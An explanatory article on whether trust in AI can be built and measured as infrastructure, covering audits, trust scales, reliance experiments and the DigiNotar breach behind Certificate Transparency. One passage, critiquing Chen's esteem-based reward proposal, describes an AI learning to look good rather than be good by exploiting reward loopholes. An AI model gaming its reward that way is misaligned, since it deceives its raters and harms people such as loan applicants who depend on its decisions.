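# Whether trust in advanced AI can be built and measured as infrastructure

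## What it means to treat trust as infrastructure

Trust infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) means the shared tests, audits, certificates and technical proofs that would let people, firms, governments and AI programs depend on AI systems they cannot check for themselves. The idea comes from older arrangements, such as the outside audits of company accounts that investors rely on and the certificates that web browsers use to confirm which site they have reached. Supporters hope something similar can work for the most capable AI. Others doubt that anyone can build or measure trust this way, or that the checkers could keep up with the technology.

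Someone who steps into an office lift, for example, depends on the strangers who built and maintain it. She cannot see the brakes and would not know how to check them. In Britain, the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 require a "competent person" to examine every lift provided for use at work, and the HSE, the national workplace safety regulator, tells owners that they are legally responsible for ensuring this happens. Coventry City Council's *Lifting Equipment Inspection/Maintenance Requirements* defines the examination as a systematic and detailed search for defects that are dangerous or might become so. According to the trade magazine SHP, passenger lifts are examined before first use and every six months after that.

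The passenger normally never sees the examiner's findings. They go to the owner, who should take the lift out of service at once if the defect is serious, according to Stannah's *A Guide on LOLER Thorough Lift Examination & Supplementary Tests*, a lift maker's advice to its customers. If the lift is running, she assumes that somebody has examined it recently. But a lift may run just as smoothly when its owner has skipped the last examination, so she relies on the owner's fear of breaking the law and, as SHP notes, of trouble over insurance. She also cannot tell by looking at a lift whether the rules cover it. According to HSE's *Passenger lifts and escalators*, they may not apply to a lift in the public area of a shopping centre.

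### Trust, and what warrants it

**Trust** is a person's or organisation's willingness to depend on something whose conduct they cannot fully check or control. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds two conditions. The person must have something to lose, and the trust must attach to a particular expectation, which the paper calls a contract. A loan officer who relies on an AI credit score meets the first condition, because a wrong score may lead the bank to lend to someone who defaults. She meets the second if she can say what she expects of the score, for example that it is accurate for salaried applicants but perhaps not for the self-employed. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether people trust "AI" without specifying what they expect it to do.

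**Trustworthiness** consists of the properties of a system that justify depending on it. The credit model is trustworthy for salaried applicants if it scores them accurately, whatever the loan officer believes. People misuse a system when they trust it more than its trustworthiness justifies, and don't use a good one when they trust it too little.

**Warranted trust** is trust that someone holds because the thing is trustworthy, and that would fall if it were not. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a well-funded developer is likely to produce both a polished interface and an accurate model, so users who judge the model by its interface will often be right. But their trust would stay the same if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, so it is unwarranted even while the model works well and nobody comes to harm. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by changing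 the model's trustworthiness and checking whether users' trust changes with it. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

The lift passenger can pass this test only with other people's help. If a brake wore out, the examiner would probably find the fault, the owner would stop the lift, and she would take the stairs. Her trust is only as well warranted as the least reliable part of this process. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this kind of trust "by proxy", in which the user relies on an expert's opinion instead of their own. They also note that the system may pose no risk to the expert, and that what makes an expert trustworthy is a separate question about trust between people.

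The passenger is a **relying party**, anyone who acts on a verdict about a system without checking the system themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model on the strength of someone else's tests is another. A **trust signal** is a certificate, rating, badge or report that shows a relying party what somebody has checked, such as a seal showing that a school chatbot met a named privacy standard. Signals matter most where buyers cannot see quality directly. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI: buyers who cannot tell a careful developer from one that merely uses the same language will discount everybody's claims, so the careful developer earns nothing extra for its care. In a survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices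 were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

**Assurance** is the work of producing and communicating evidence that a claim about a system or organisation is true. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. A bank does all three when it gathers data on how its credit model treats different groups, compares the results with a published standard, and sends the findings to its regulator. The government considers standards essential because without them "we have advice, not assurance".

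An **evaluation**, in the narrow sense, is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves under set conditions, such as giving a model a hundred faulty programs and counting how many it repairs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations operating them. It reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model.

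An **audit** is an independent check of an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues propose audits for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Auditors would test the model, examine training processes and governance records, and interview staff. This access matters because some risks do not show up in a model's answers. For example, a model could do well on every evaluation even if its developer's security were too weak to stop a thief from copying it.

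### What makes something infrastructure

*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) gives the most useful account of infrastructure for this purpose. It describes a software project that failed, a shared computer system built for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm. Over three years, the project's ethnographers visited 25 laboratories and spoke to more than 100 biologists. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and many turned to the early web instead.

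Star and Ruhleder conclude that infrastructure is a relation between a technology and the people whose work depends on it. Water pipes, for example, are infrastructure to the cook who uses them but not to the plumber who repairs them. They therefore ask *when* something is infrastructure rather than *what* infrastructure is.

They list eight features of infrastructure. It reaches beyond a single event or site, which is the closest they come to calling it shared. It embodies standards, so it can connect to other systems. People do not have to reassemble it for each task, and they notice it mainly when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. It is built on an installed base. For example, optical fibres run along old railway lines, and computer keyboards use the typewriter's layout. It also sits inside other structures, newcomers learn it as they join a community, and it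 and the habits of a trade shape each other.

On this view, even good published AI evaluations become infrastructure for a hospital only when its purchasing department routinely uses the results. Star and Ruhleder observe that the internet does not work as a means of communication for a blind person without a Braille terminal. Similarly, an audit report that only specialists can follow does not work for a small school without specialists.

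The main promise of treating trust as infrastructure is that someone does a check once and many others use the result. Suppose twenty hospitals are each choosing among five diagnostic models. They would run a hundred tests if every hospital tested every model, but only five if one competent body tested each model and shared the results. Brundage and colleagues expect shared assessments to help most where an organisation has little AI expertise of its own.

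If the twenty hospitals share a test, an error in it misleads all of them at once, whereas hospitals testing separately would probably not all make the same error. A result from one hospital also may not hold in the next, because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, a medical model may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features. Change over time is an even harder problem. Examining a passenger lift twice a year makes sense because lifts change slowly, but an AI company may adjust a model, or the software around it, at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

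People also take a risk when they stop noticing what they rely on. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes research on "trust transfer", in which people extend their trust in the internet, their phones or a search engine to a new AI system before they have used it. Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, that trust is initially unwarranted unless the familiar technology is a reliable guide to the new one.

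### Five questions for any system of trust

Anyone judging an arrangement of this kind, for lifts or for AI, can ask the same five questions of it.

1. *What does the checker vouch for?* The lift examiner vouches for the absence of dangerous defects on the day. With AI the object might be one model's score, a finished product in a particular workplace, or a company's safety practices, and buyers can easily take a verdict on one for a verdict on another. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that most current assurance covers a model's outputs in controlled settings, and so leaves out who will use the system and under what oversight.

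2. *On what evidence?* Jacovi and colleagues set a demanding standard here: a system should be able to pass the test only if it can keep the contract. It also matters how much of the evidence the checker gathered first-hand and how much came from the company under examination.

3. *Who checks, and who pays?* A lift owner has to see that the examination happens, and so presumably hires the examiner. Where the party under judgment chooses and pays its judge, the arrangement goes by the name "auditee pays". It gives the judge a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

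4. *How does the verdict reach relying parties?* It has to arrive before they decide, in a form they can use. For confidential AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

5. *What happens when it is wrong?* The checker may have made a mistake, or the system may have changed since. Either way somebody has to find out, withdraw the trust signal so that people stop acting on it (this is **revocation**), and settle who bears the loss.

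### Different meanings of "trust infrastructure"

People who write about "trust infrastructure" for AI have different relying parties in mind. *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats trust infrastructure as a source of national advantage. Nguyen argues that the first country to establish credible validation, incident reporting and authentication will set the standards its allies adopt. The model is aviation, where American investigators analysed crashes openly, pilots and others could report near misses under protection, and foreign carriers adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners demanded them. Chinese state certification, by contrast, speeds up deployment at home, but European and allied buyers give it little weight. Nguyen's relying parties are mostly procurement officers, boards and insurers.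 The aviation example makes the argument plausible, but Nguyen gives no figures for the higher prices that assured AI is supposed to command, and the split Nguyen describes between assured and unassured markets is largely a forecast.

In its article on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, calls for a "public infrastructure for AI governance". This would be a federated network of AI safety, security and trust institutes, modeled on the internet, with common standards and no central authority. The institutes would report incidents in a common format and exchange test methods. Nguyen hopes that American standards will become global benchmarks. The Atlantic Council worries about that kind of outcome, because institutions in a handful of countries already build, evaluate and govern many of the most influential models, and their tests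 may not show how a system performs in other languages and societies. Star and Ruhleder similarly warned in 1996 that loose talk of "national information infrastructures" could end with one powerful group's agenda becoming the standard.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues use "infrastructure" to mean independent certification that would let buyers and investors compare AI systems and reward the better ones.

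*Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), differs most from all of these. Its "trust infrastructure" consists of cryptography and secure hardware for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on someone's behalf over many steps. With it, agents could make binding agreements with each other. For example, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted a customer's financial history after the loan decision. ARIA leaves it to others to make agents capable and faithful to their users' wishes, and expects to make progress even with agents that are "stupid" and "misaligned". It also wants agents to deal with each other without intermediaries, whereas Nguyen and the Atlantic Council want stronger intermediaries, namely auditors, standards bodies and public institutes.

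## Measuring people's trust in AI

An AI certificate works if it leads people to rely on good systems and avoid bad ones. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can achieve this by design. Anyone who tries also has to measure whether people's trust has become better placed, which is harder than measuring whether it has grown.

### The objection that nobody can engineer trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that nobody can obtain trust "by direct methods", because the other party decides whether to give it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine for their children trusted too little.

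To judge whether to trust someone, people need evidence of that person's honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Such evidence is hard to get because people who lack these qualities have to hide the fact. Audits can supply some of this evidence indirectly, so O'Neill's argument allows for trust infrastructure, but it rules out judging that infrastructure by how much trust it produces.

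O'Neill is pessimistic about existing audits. She observes that over twenty or thirty years, institutions faced increasingly strict systems of accountability, while polls generally showed falling trust in them. She blames this partly on reports that outsiders could not use. But trust may also have fallen because the audits worked and exposed people who had never deserved trust. The polls cannot show which explanation is right because, as O'Neill says, they contain no useful evidence about trustworthiness.

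Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, raises a different difficulty. She distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Shoppers may rely on a shopkeeper to keep poisoned food off his shelves because he wants to protect his profits. They trust him only if they also count on his goodwill, meaning that he wants his customers to come to no harm. The difference shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have betrayed them or let them down. (*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers remember the betrayal and forget that Baier also allowed for being let down.)

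If Baier is right, inspections and fines produce reliance at best, and they may even displace trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, at least beyond some threshold, the less they trust that person. A lecture published by the University of Cambridge goes further, arguing that people with a proof or a guarantee don't need trust. But every guarantee is incomplete, the lecture adds, so at some point people still have to trust the guardians.

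But goodwill is a doubtful test of trust even between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model needs to know how often the model is right and whether its maker will admit faults, and it can depend on both without presuming goodwill. Baier's distinction between trust and reliance matters more when the system has discretion. She describes a babysitter who decides, with the best intentions, to paint the nursery purple. The parents had probably never thought to forbid this, and an inspector checking for known faults would not have looked for it.

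In *AI and Trust*, Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is confidence in a friend's character and intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. He would count much of what Baier regards as reliance as social trust. Someone with a package to send across town can ask a friend or pay the Post Office. Morals and reputation help make the friend reliable, while laws and security technologies help make the Post Office reliable. Only social trust can scale to a worldwide delivery system, and on this view people have been engineering it for a long time.

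Schneier worries that people will confuse the two kinds of trust when they use AI, because it talks like a friend but works like a service. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's maker. He expects companies to exploit the confusion, and concludes that only government can make AI services trustworthy, by regulating the companies behind them. That conclusion is stronger than his own examples support, since he credits Uber, a private company, with making taxi driving safer through surveillance and star ratings. Still, Uber had a commercial reason to make drivers and passengers dependable to each other, and less reason to make itself dependable to either. An AI company that vouches for its own product has the same weaker incentive to make itself dependable.

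*Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) gives the most direct defence of engineering trust. Chen argues that people now build so many plans around AI systems that they are increasingly likely to feel betrayed when one fails, which is Chen's reply to those who say that people merely rely on machines. Chen admits that vulnerability alone doesn't establish trust, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes but do not resent them. The argument therefore also depends on AI systems having something like intentions, even if these come only from the people who design and use them.

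Chen uses "trust-engineering" for a middle course between making a machine reliable and giving it a virtuous character. Engineers would make systems robust and also make them respond to the fact that people are counting on them. Chen rejects giving robots the smiling or baby-like faces that people tend to trust, because a face doesn't make a machine more trustworthy. Chen prefers to put people's esteem for a system into its reward function, the formula that scores its actions while it learns by trial and error. For example, lenders, economists and government agencies would rate a credit-scoring system, and the system would learn to act in ways that kept its ratings high.

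O'Neill's objection applies directly to this proposal. Esteem is an attitude, and a system that learns to maximise it may learn to look good instead of being good. Chen concedes in a footnote that a system might exploit loopholes in its reward, but answers that all AI researchers face this problem. They do, but the problem is worse here because a deceiver would seek other people's good opinion. Chen's list of raters also omits loan applicants, although a wrong decision may deny them a loan they deserved. Chen also offers a more modest version, in which people demand trustworthiness from the companies, researchers and users around an AI system rather than from the system itself. That version is much easier to defend, and Schneier could probably accept it.

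Jacovi and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by asking only whether trust depends causally on trustworthiness. An engineer can work on that dependence without making anyone trust anything. But careful people can still be wrong about whom to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is actually trustworthy. An investor who relied on a thorough audit that missed a fraud had justified trust, but it was not well-grounded. Trust infrastructure can give people good evidence, but how often their trust is well-grounded will depend on how often the checkers make mistakes.

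### What questionnaires ask

The most common way to find out whether people trust something is to ask them. One measure based on this approach is the Human–AI Trust Scale, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025. They collected 63 statements from earlier questionnaires about machines and about people, and added nine more after interviews and focus groups. They then presented all 72 statements to 1,546 adults in China and the United States.

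Factor analysis looks for statements whose answers rise and fall together. Suppose that people who agree that "AI is my close friend" also tend to agree that they like chatting with AI to relax, whether or not they think it reliable. The analysis then treats both statements as signs of one underlying factor, and gives each a "loading" that shows how closely it follows that factor. After dropping statements that were redundant or did not clearly belong to one factor, Sun and colleagues kept 22 statements in four groups, which together accounted for about 57% of the variation in answers:

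| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "I feel that the AI is a part of me" |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable" |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen" |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive" |

The mathematics supported either four or five factors, and the researchers chose four partly because four were easier to interpret. They also named the factors themselves. When they gave the 22 statements to a new sample of 1,426 people, the same four groups fitted the new answers well. This is good evidence that the four attitudes exist and that people can hold them in different combinations. For example, someone may feel close to a chatbot and also suspect it of deceiving them.

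The scale is much weaker evidence about whether anyone's trust is well placed. To check that it measured something real, Sun and colleagues compared its scores with other answers from the same people. Trust rose with how important people said generative AI was in their lives (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match), how often they used it (0.44) and how addicted to it they felt (0.38). None of these figures depends on whether the AI gave correct answers, so a compulsive user of a bad chatbot could score very high on trust.

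Some of the statements also contain the confusion of friend and service that Schneier describes. One is that the respondent could confide in AI and know that "he/she" would not discuss their concerns with others. But whether a conversation stays private depends on how the company stores and uses it. A person who agrees is probably judging the chatbot's manners, and may never have thought about the company's data policy.

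Baier's *Trust* describes trust as cognitive, affective and conative at once, meaning that it involves the will as well as belief and feeling. Researchers can ask about all three in a questionnaire, but the answers can't show what people will do when they have something to lose.

### Surveys of the public

O'Neill cites a 2007 poll by the British firm Ipsos MORI in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. She objects that people answer such questions about a whole profession, although they may distrust their own doctor and admire a particular reporter. This problem is worse in polls about trust in "AI", since the word covers spam filters, chatbots and software that reads X-rays.

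The respondents also have to resemble the public. Sun and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people between November 2024 and April 2025, but they recruited them from online panels, Credamo in China and Prolific in the United States. The Chinese respondents had an average age of about 31, and more than two thirds were women. In the second round, the researchers screened out people who had never used generative AI, which suits a study of users but excludes people who avoid it because they distrust it.

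In the first round, Americans rated the importance of generative AI in their daily lives at 2.94 on average. In the second round, a different group of Americans from the same panel rated it at 4.87, while the Chinese average rose only from 5.58 to 5.77. A different mix of panel members, or a change in how the researchers asked the question, is a more likely explanation for the American increase than such a large change in daily life within six months.

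Trust is also hard to compare between countries. Sun and colleagues found that the four-factor structure was similar in China and the United States, but that respondents with the same underlying level of trust answered some statements differently in the two countries. A raw gap between two national averages may therefore partly reflect how people use the answer scale. Single-question polls cannot detect or correct for this.

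### Watching what users do

Experiments on reliance record behaviour. Typically, a participant answers a question, sees an AI system's answer, and then decides whether to keep her own or switch. If researchers don't collect the first answer, they can only count how often she agrees with the AI, which includes cases where she would have given the same answer without it.

The user must also need the AI's help. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment can't measure trust if the task is trivial or if a mistake has no consequences. They applied this standard to ERASER, a collection of language tasks for studying how AI systems explain themselves. Only two or three of the tasks were both laborious enough for people to want help and serious enough for an error to matter. One was reading a report of a clinical trial to find out whether a treatment had worked.

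Even with a suitable task, the share of an assistant's answers that users accept can be a misleading measure of trust. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and three users each accept 90 of its answers.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 10 |
| Ben | 70 | 20 |
| Someone who picks 90 at random (on average) | 72 | 18 |

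All three have an acceptance rate of 90%. Anna accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so she can partly tell them apart. Ben accepts 87.5% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, which is worse than picking at random. If each replaces the rejected answers with their own and gets half of those right, Anna ends up with 85 correct answers and Ben with 75. Ben would have had 80 if he had accepted everything the assistant said, and he could only match that by getting all ten of his own answers right.

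Researchers often say they want "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches trustworthiness. The example shows that matching the overall level is not enough. Anna and Ben might both say, correctly, that the assistant is right about 80% of the time, but Anna can tell better than Ben *when* it is right. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation shows which kinds of case the model gets right, a user can sensibly rely on it for those. A better measure than the acceptance rate is therefore the share of right answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Anna scores 50 percentage points, the random picker zero, and Ben minus 12.5.

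Researchers can use the same counts to run Jacovi and colleagues' causal test of warranted trust. If the assistant drops from 80 right answers to 50 and Ben still accepts 90, his trust does not depend on its quality. The result depends on how large the change is and how long users have to notice it, so a small effect after ten questions may only mean that users needed more questions to notice the change. Jacovi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who had some grasp of the mathematics, developed unwarranted trust in models.

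For trust infrastructure, the causal test needs an extra step, because most people who rely on a model will never notice for themselves that it has got worse, just as a lift passenger does not notice a worn brake. The experimenter would have to worsen the model, let the auditor or certifier check it as usual, and then see whether users' trust fell. If it did not, the checker may have missed the change or users may have ignored the warning, and these problems need different fixes.

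### Studies that confuse trust with trustworthiness

Much research fails to distinguish trust in AI from the trustworthiness of AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. The review started with 241 articles from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that helped to explain, measure or model it. It found a "problematic conflation" between measuring trust and measuring trustworthiness. Some of the papers used rating scales or counted how often people agreed with an AI, while others reported technical scores such as precision, and the review found little theory to connect these measures.

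Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly check that their measures captured what they were meant to. Five of the other nine used surveys to check. Mehrotra and colleagues count these as checks on trustworthiness, which is hard to reconcile with their own complaint, because a survey records what respondents believe about a system. In one of the five, Pareek and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 300 participants on how trust in an AI adviser grows, erodes and recovers. That is a sensible way to study trust, but the participants' answers cannot establish whether the adviser deserved it.

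The review covers only two conferences, and choosing which papers to include required judgement. Its criticism still matters in practice, because a company that wants to show that its product is trustworthy will find published methods that amount to asking customers whether they like it.

### Whether labels improve trust

A label can raise people's trust in AI products without helping them tell good products from bad. In a market of 100 AI products, half of them good, a certifier might label 45 of the good products and five of the bad ones. A buyer who picks a labelled product at random would then get a good one nine times in ten. If a lax certifier labelled 45 of each, the buyer's chance would be one in two, the same as without the label. Buyers who know only that a label exists may trust it equally in both cases, so a survey asking whether labels make people more confident could find the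 same increase in each.

Mehrotra and colleagues list one study of certification labels among their 43 papers, by Scharowski and colleagues (2023), which combined interviews with a later survey. Those methods can show what people want from a label and whether they say it would reassure them. To find out whether a label moves trust in the right direction, researchers would have to attach it to systems of known quality, some good and some bad, and record which answers people accepted with and without it. A successful label would make people behave more like Anna. A label that only made people accept more answers would help them with the good systems but harm them with the bad ones.

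School league tables give some idea of what can go wrong. O'Neill notes that parents can follow them much more easily than a full report. But ranking schools by average exam passes assumes that a pass in one subject is worth the same as a pass in any other, which many people doubt. The table reaches more people than the report would, but gives them a less reliable reason to choose one school over another.

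Jacovi and colleagues want explanations of AI systems to make people trust bad systems less as well as good systems more. The same standard applies to certificates, but it is harder for them to meet because a bad product usually carries no warning. The buyer has to notice that the certificate is missing and know that a good product would have one.

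## Web certificates, a trust system built by engineers

A web browser checks for a certificate whenever someone opens a secure website and shows a warning if it finds a problem, whereas a buyer of AI products may not notice that a certificate is missing. Most people rely on web certificates without ever looking at one, much as they rely on lift examinations. The system failed badly in 2011, and the repair took more than a decade to reach all the main browsers.

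### How a browser checks a website

When a customer types her bank's address, her request crosses networks run by strangers, such as a café's wifi. Any of these strangers could send back a copy of the bank's page and collect her password. The browser distinguishes the bank's server from an impostor in five steps.

1. The bank creates a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Only the private key can produce the bank's digital signature, but anyone can use the public key to check it.
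2. The bank sends its public key to a **certificate authority**, an organisation that issues certificates. The authority checks that the applicant controls the bank's domain name, for example by asking it to put a particular file on the website. It then issues a certificate, a small file containing the domain name, the public key and an expiry date, and signs it with its own private key.
3. When the customer connects, the bank's server sends the certificate and signs a fresh piece of data. The signature shows that the server holds the matching private key, so an impostor gains nothing by copying the certificate.
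4. The browser checks the authority's signature. It needs the authority's public key for this, which usually comes in a second certificate that a more senior key has signed. The browser follows this chain up to a "root" certificate, which has no other key above it.
5. The browser looks for the root on a list of roots that its maker accepts. If the root is there, the domain name matches and nothing has expired, the page opens.

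Signatures can prove which authority issued a certificate, but the customer depends on the browser maker's choice of roots for assurance that the authority was careful.

*Certificate Transparency*, an article by Laurie, one of the Google engineers who designed the later repair, reports that there are several hundred certificate authorities and that any of them can vouch for any domain name. A bank that picks the most careful authority is therefore still exposed to false certificates from the most careless one. Suppose there are 300 authorities, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker issue false certificates. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one authority fails in a given year, which is all an attacker needs, is about 26%.

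### The DigiNotar failure

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the network holding its signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

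The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out others. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), lists Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Mossad among the names on them. DigiNotar kept its signing servers in a room with strong physical protection, but a single username and weak password gave access to all of them over the network.

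DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff restored a routine check that had stopped working and found that some certificates did not match the company's office records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm, and believed by the end of July that it had contained the break-in. *Operation Black Tulip*, published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

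It had missed a certificate that worked for any address ending in google.com. During August, somebody used the certificate to impersonate Google, probably by corrupting the internet's address directory so that people's browsers went to the wrong server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. The attacker could have read victims' email and, as Prins warned, used it to reset their Facebook and Twitter passwords.

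The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Google had built an extra check into Chrome for its own sites, so the browser rejected the certificate even though it came from an accepted authority. It was lucky that the impersonated company also made the victim's browser. A small bank would probably have had no such check, and even the Google certificate took 49 days to expose.

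DigiNotar's revocation method also had a serious gap. A browser could check a certificate's status with the company's server, but the server normally returned "good" for any certificate missing from the company's records, including the false Google certificate. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to accept only certificates known to be valid.

By then nobody could separate the genuine certificates from the false ones. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a log with no sign of fraud was not evidence that none had occurred. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recounts how Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to reject every certificate DigiNotar had issued. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

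The revocation also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Laurie writes that it stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market. Some certificates stayed in use for weeks because so much depended on them. DigiNotar's government certificates remained valid until 28 September, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some of its own, with extra security measures, even after the final round of revocations in November.

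### Certificate Transparency

Two months after the bankruptcy, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed a way to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Every certificate would go into a public log, browsers would reject certificates that were not logged, and domain owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested.

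Google could instead have offered every website pinning, the extra check that had caught the DigiNotar certificate. With pinning, a site tells browsers in advance which certificates to accept. But if the site loses its key, it stays unreachable until the pin expires, and a pin that expires soon enough to avoid this gives little protection.

A public log is only useful if its operator cannot quietly delete an entry or show different versions to different people. The technical specification *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses a structure called a **Merkle tree** to prevent this. The tree relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and in this system it is 32 bytes long. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

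Suppose a log holds eight certificates, A to H. The operator hashes each certificate, combines the eight hashes in pairs to make four, combines those in pairs to make two, and combines the last two into a single root hash. (This root hash is unrelated to the root certificates in browsers.) The operator signs the root hash and publishes it.

To prove that certificate A is in the log, the operator supplies an **inclusion proof** made up of three hashes: the hash of B, the hash covering C and D, and the hash covering E to H. Anyone can combine A's hash with the first, the result with the second, and that result with the third. If the final hash matches the published root, A must be in the log.

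The proof needs three hashes because eight is 2 × 2 × 2, and each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of about a billion (2³⁰) certificates therefore needs a proof of about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, whereas a list of every certificate's hash would take up more than 30 gigabytes.

A similar proof shows that nobody has altered old entries. If the log held only A to D yesterday, yesterday's root is the hash covering the left half of today's tree. The operator supplies the hash covering E to H, and anyone can combine it with yesterday's root to get today's. If the operator had removed or changed A since then, the result would not match today's root. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

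Browsers don't normally wait for these proofs. A large log needs time to coordinate its copies in different places, perhaps hours or days after a fault, and the certificate authorities refused to delay every certificate that long. So the log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. The browser checks for the timestamp, and others can check later that the log added the certificate on time.

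A dishonest log could show one version of its contents to a victim and another to the domain owner. Laurie and colleagues want everyone who uses a log to compare the signed roots they received, since two conflicting roots would prove the operator had cheated. But the specification left the method for a later document, and Laurie's article treats this comparison as the hard part of the design.

Programs called **monitors** download every new entry, check that the entries produce the published root, and search for domain names that interest their owners. The log does not verify that a certificate is genuine. If a domain owner never looks, or the authority refuses to revoke, a false certificate may still work even though it is publicly logged.

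If browsers had enforced this system in 2011, they would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless he had logged it. If he had logged it, Google's monitors could have spotted it within a few days at most, even if he had deleted DigiNotar's own records.

Böck (2018), in *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory*, reports that the logs had already played a major role in uncovering certificate authorities' mistakes.

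Chrome introduced its logging requirement in stages. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, the browser required logging from January 2015 for "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks the organisation's legal identity, and from June 2016 for all new certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. In October 2016 the Chrome team announced that it wanted to extend the rule to every public authority. It later changed the starting date to give other browsers more time, as Sleevi (2017) explains in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. The extended rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Chrome began to enforce it that July, according to the US government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*.

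Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*), more than thirteen years after the proposal. Firefox users had gained some protection earlier, because a false certificate that Chrome would reject was already less useful to an attacker.

### Who disciplines the authorities

Website owners choose their certificate authority and pay it, unless its certificates are free. This form of "auditee pays" could easily reward laxity, because browsers treat a sloppy authority's certificates the same as a careful one's. But an authority also has to satisfy the browser makers, who are not its customers. If they drop it from their lists of trusted authorities, browsers stop accepting its certificates and its customers leave.

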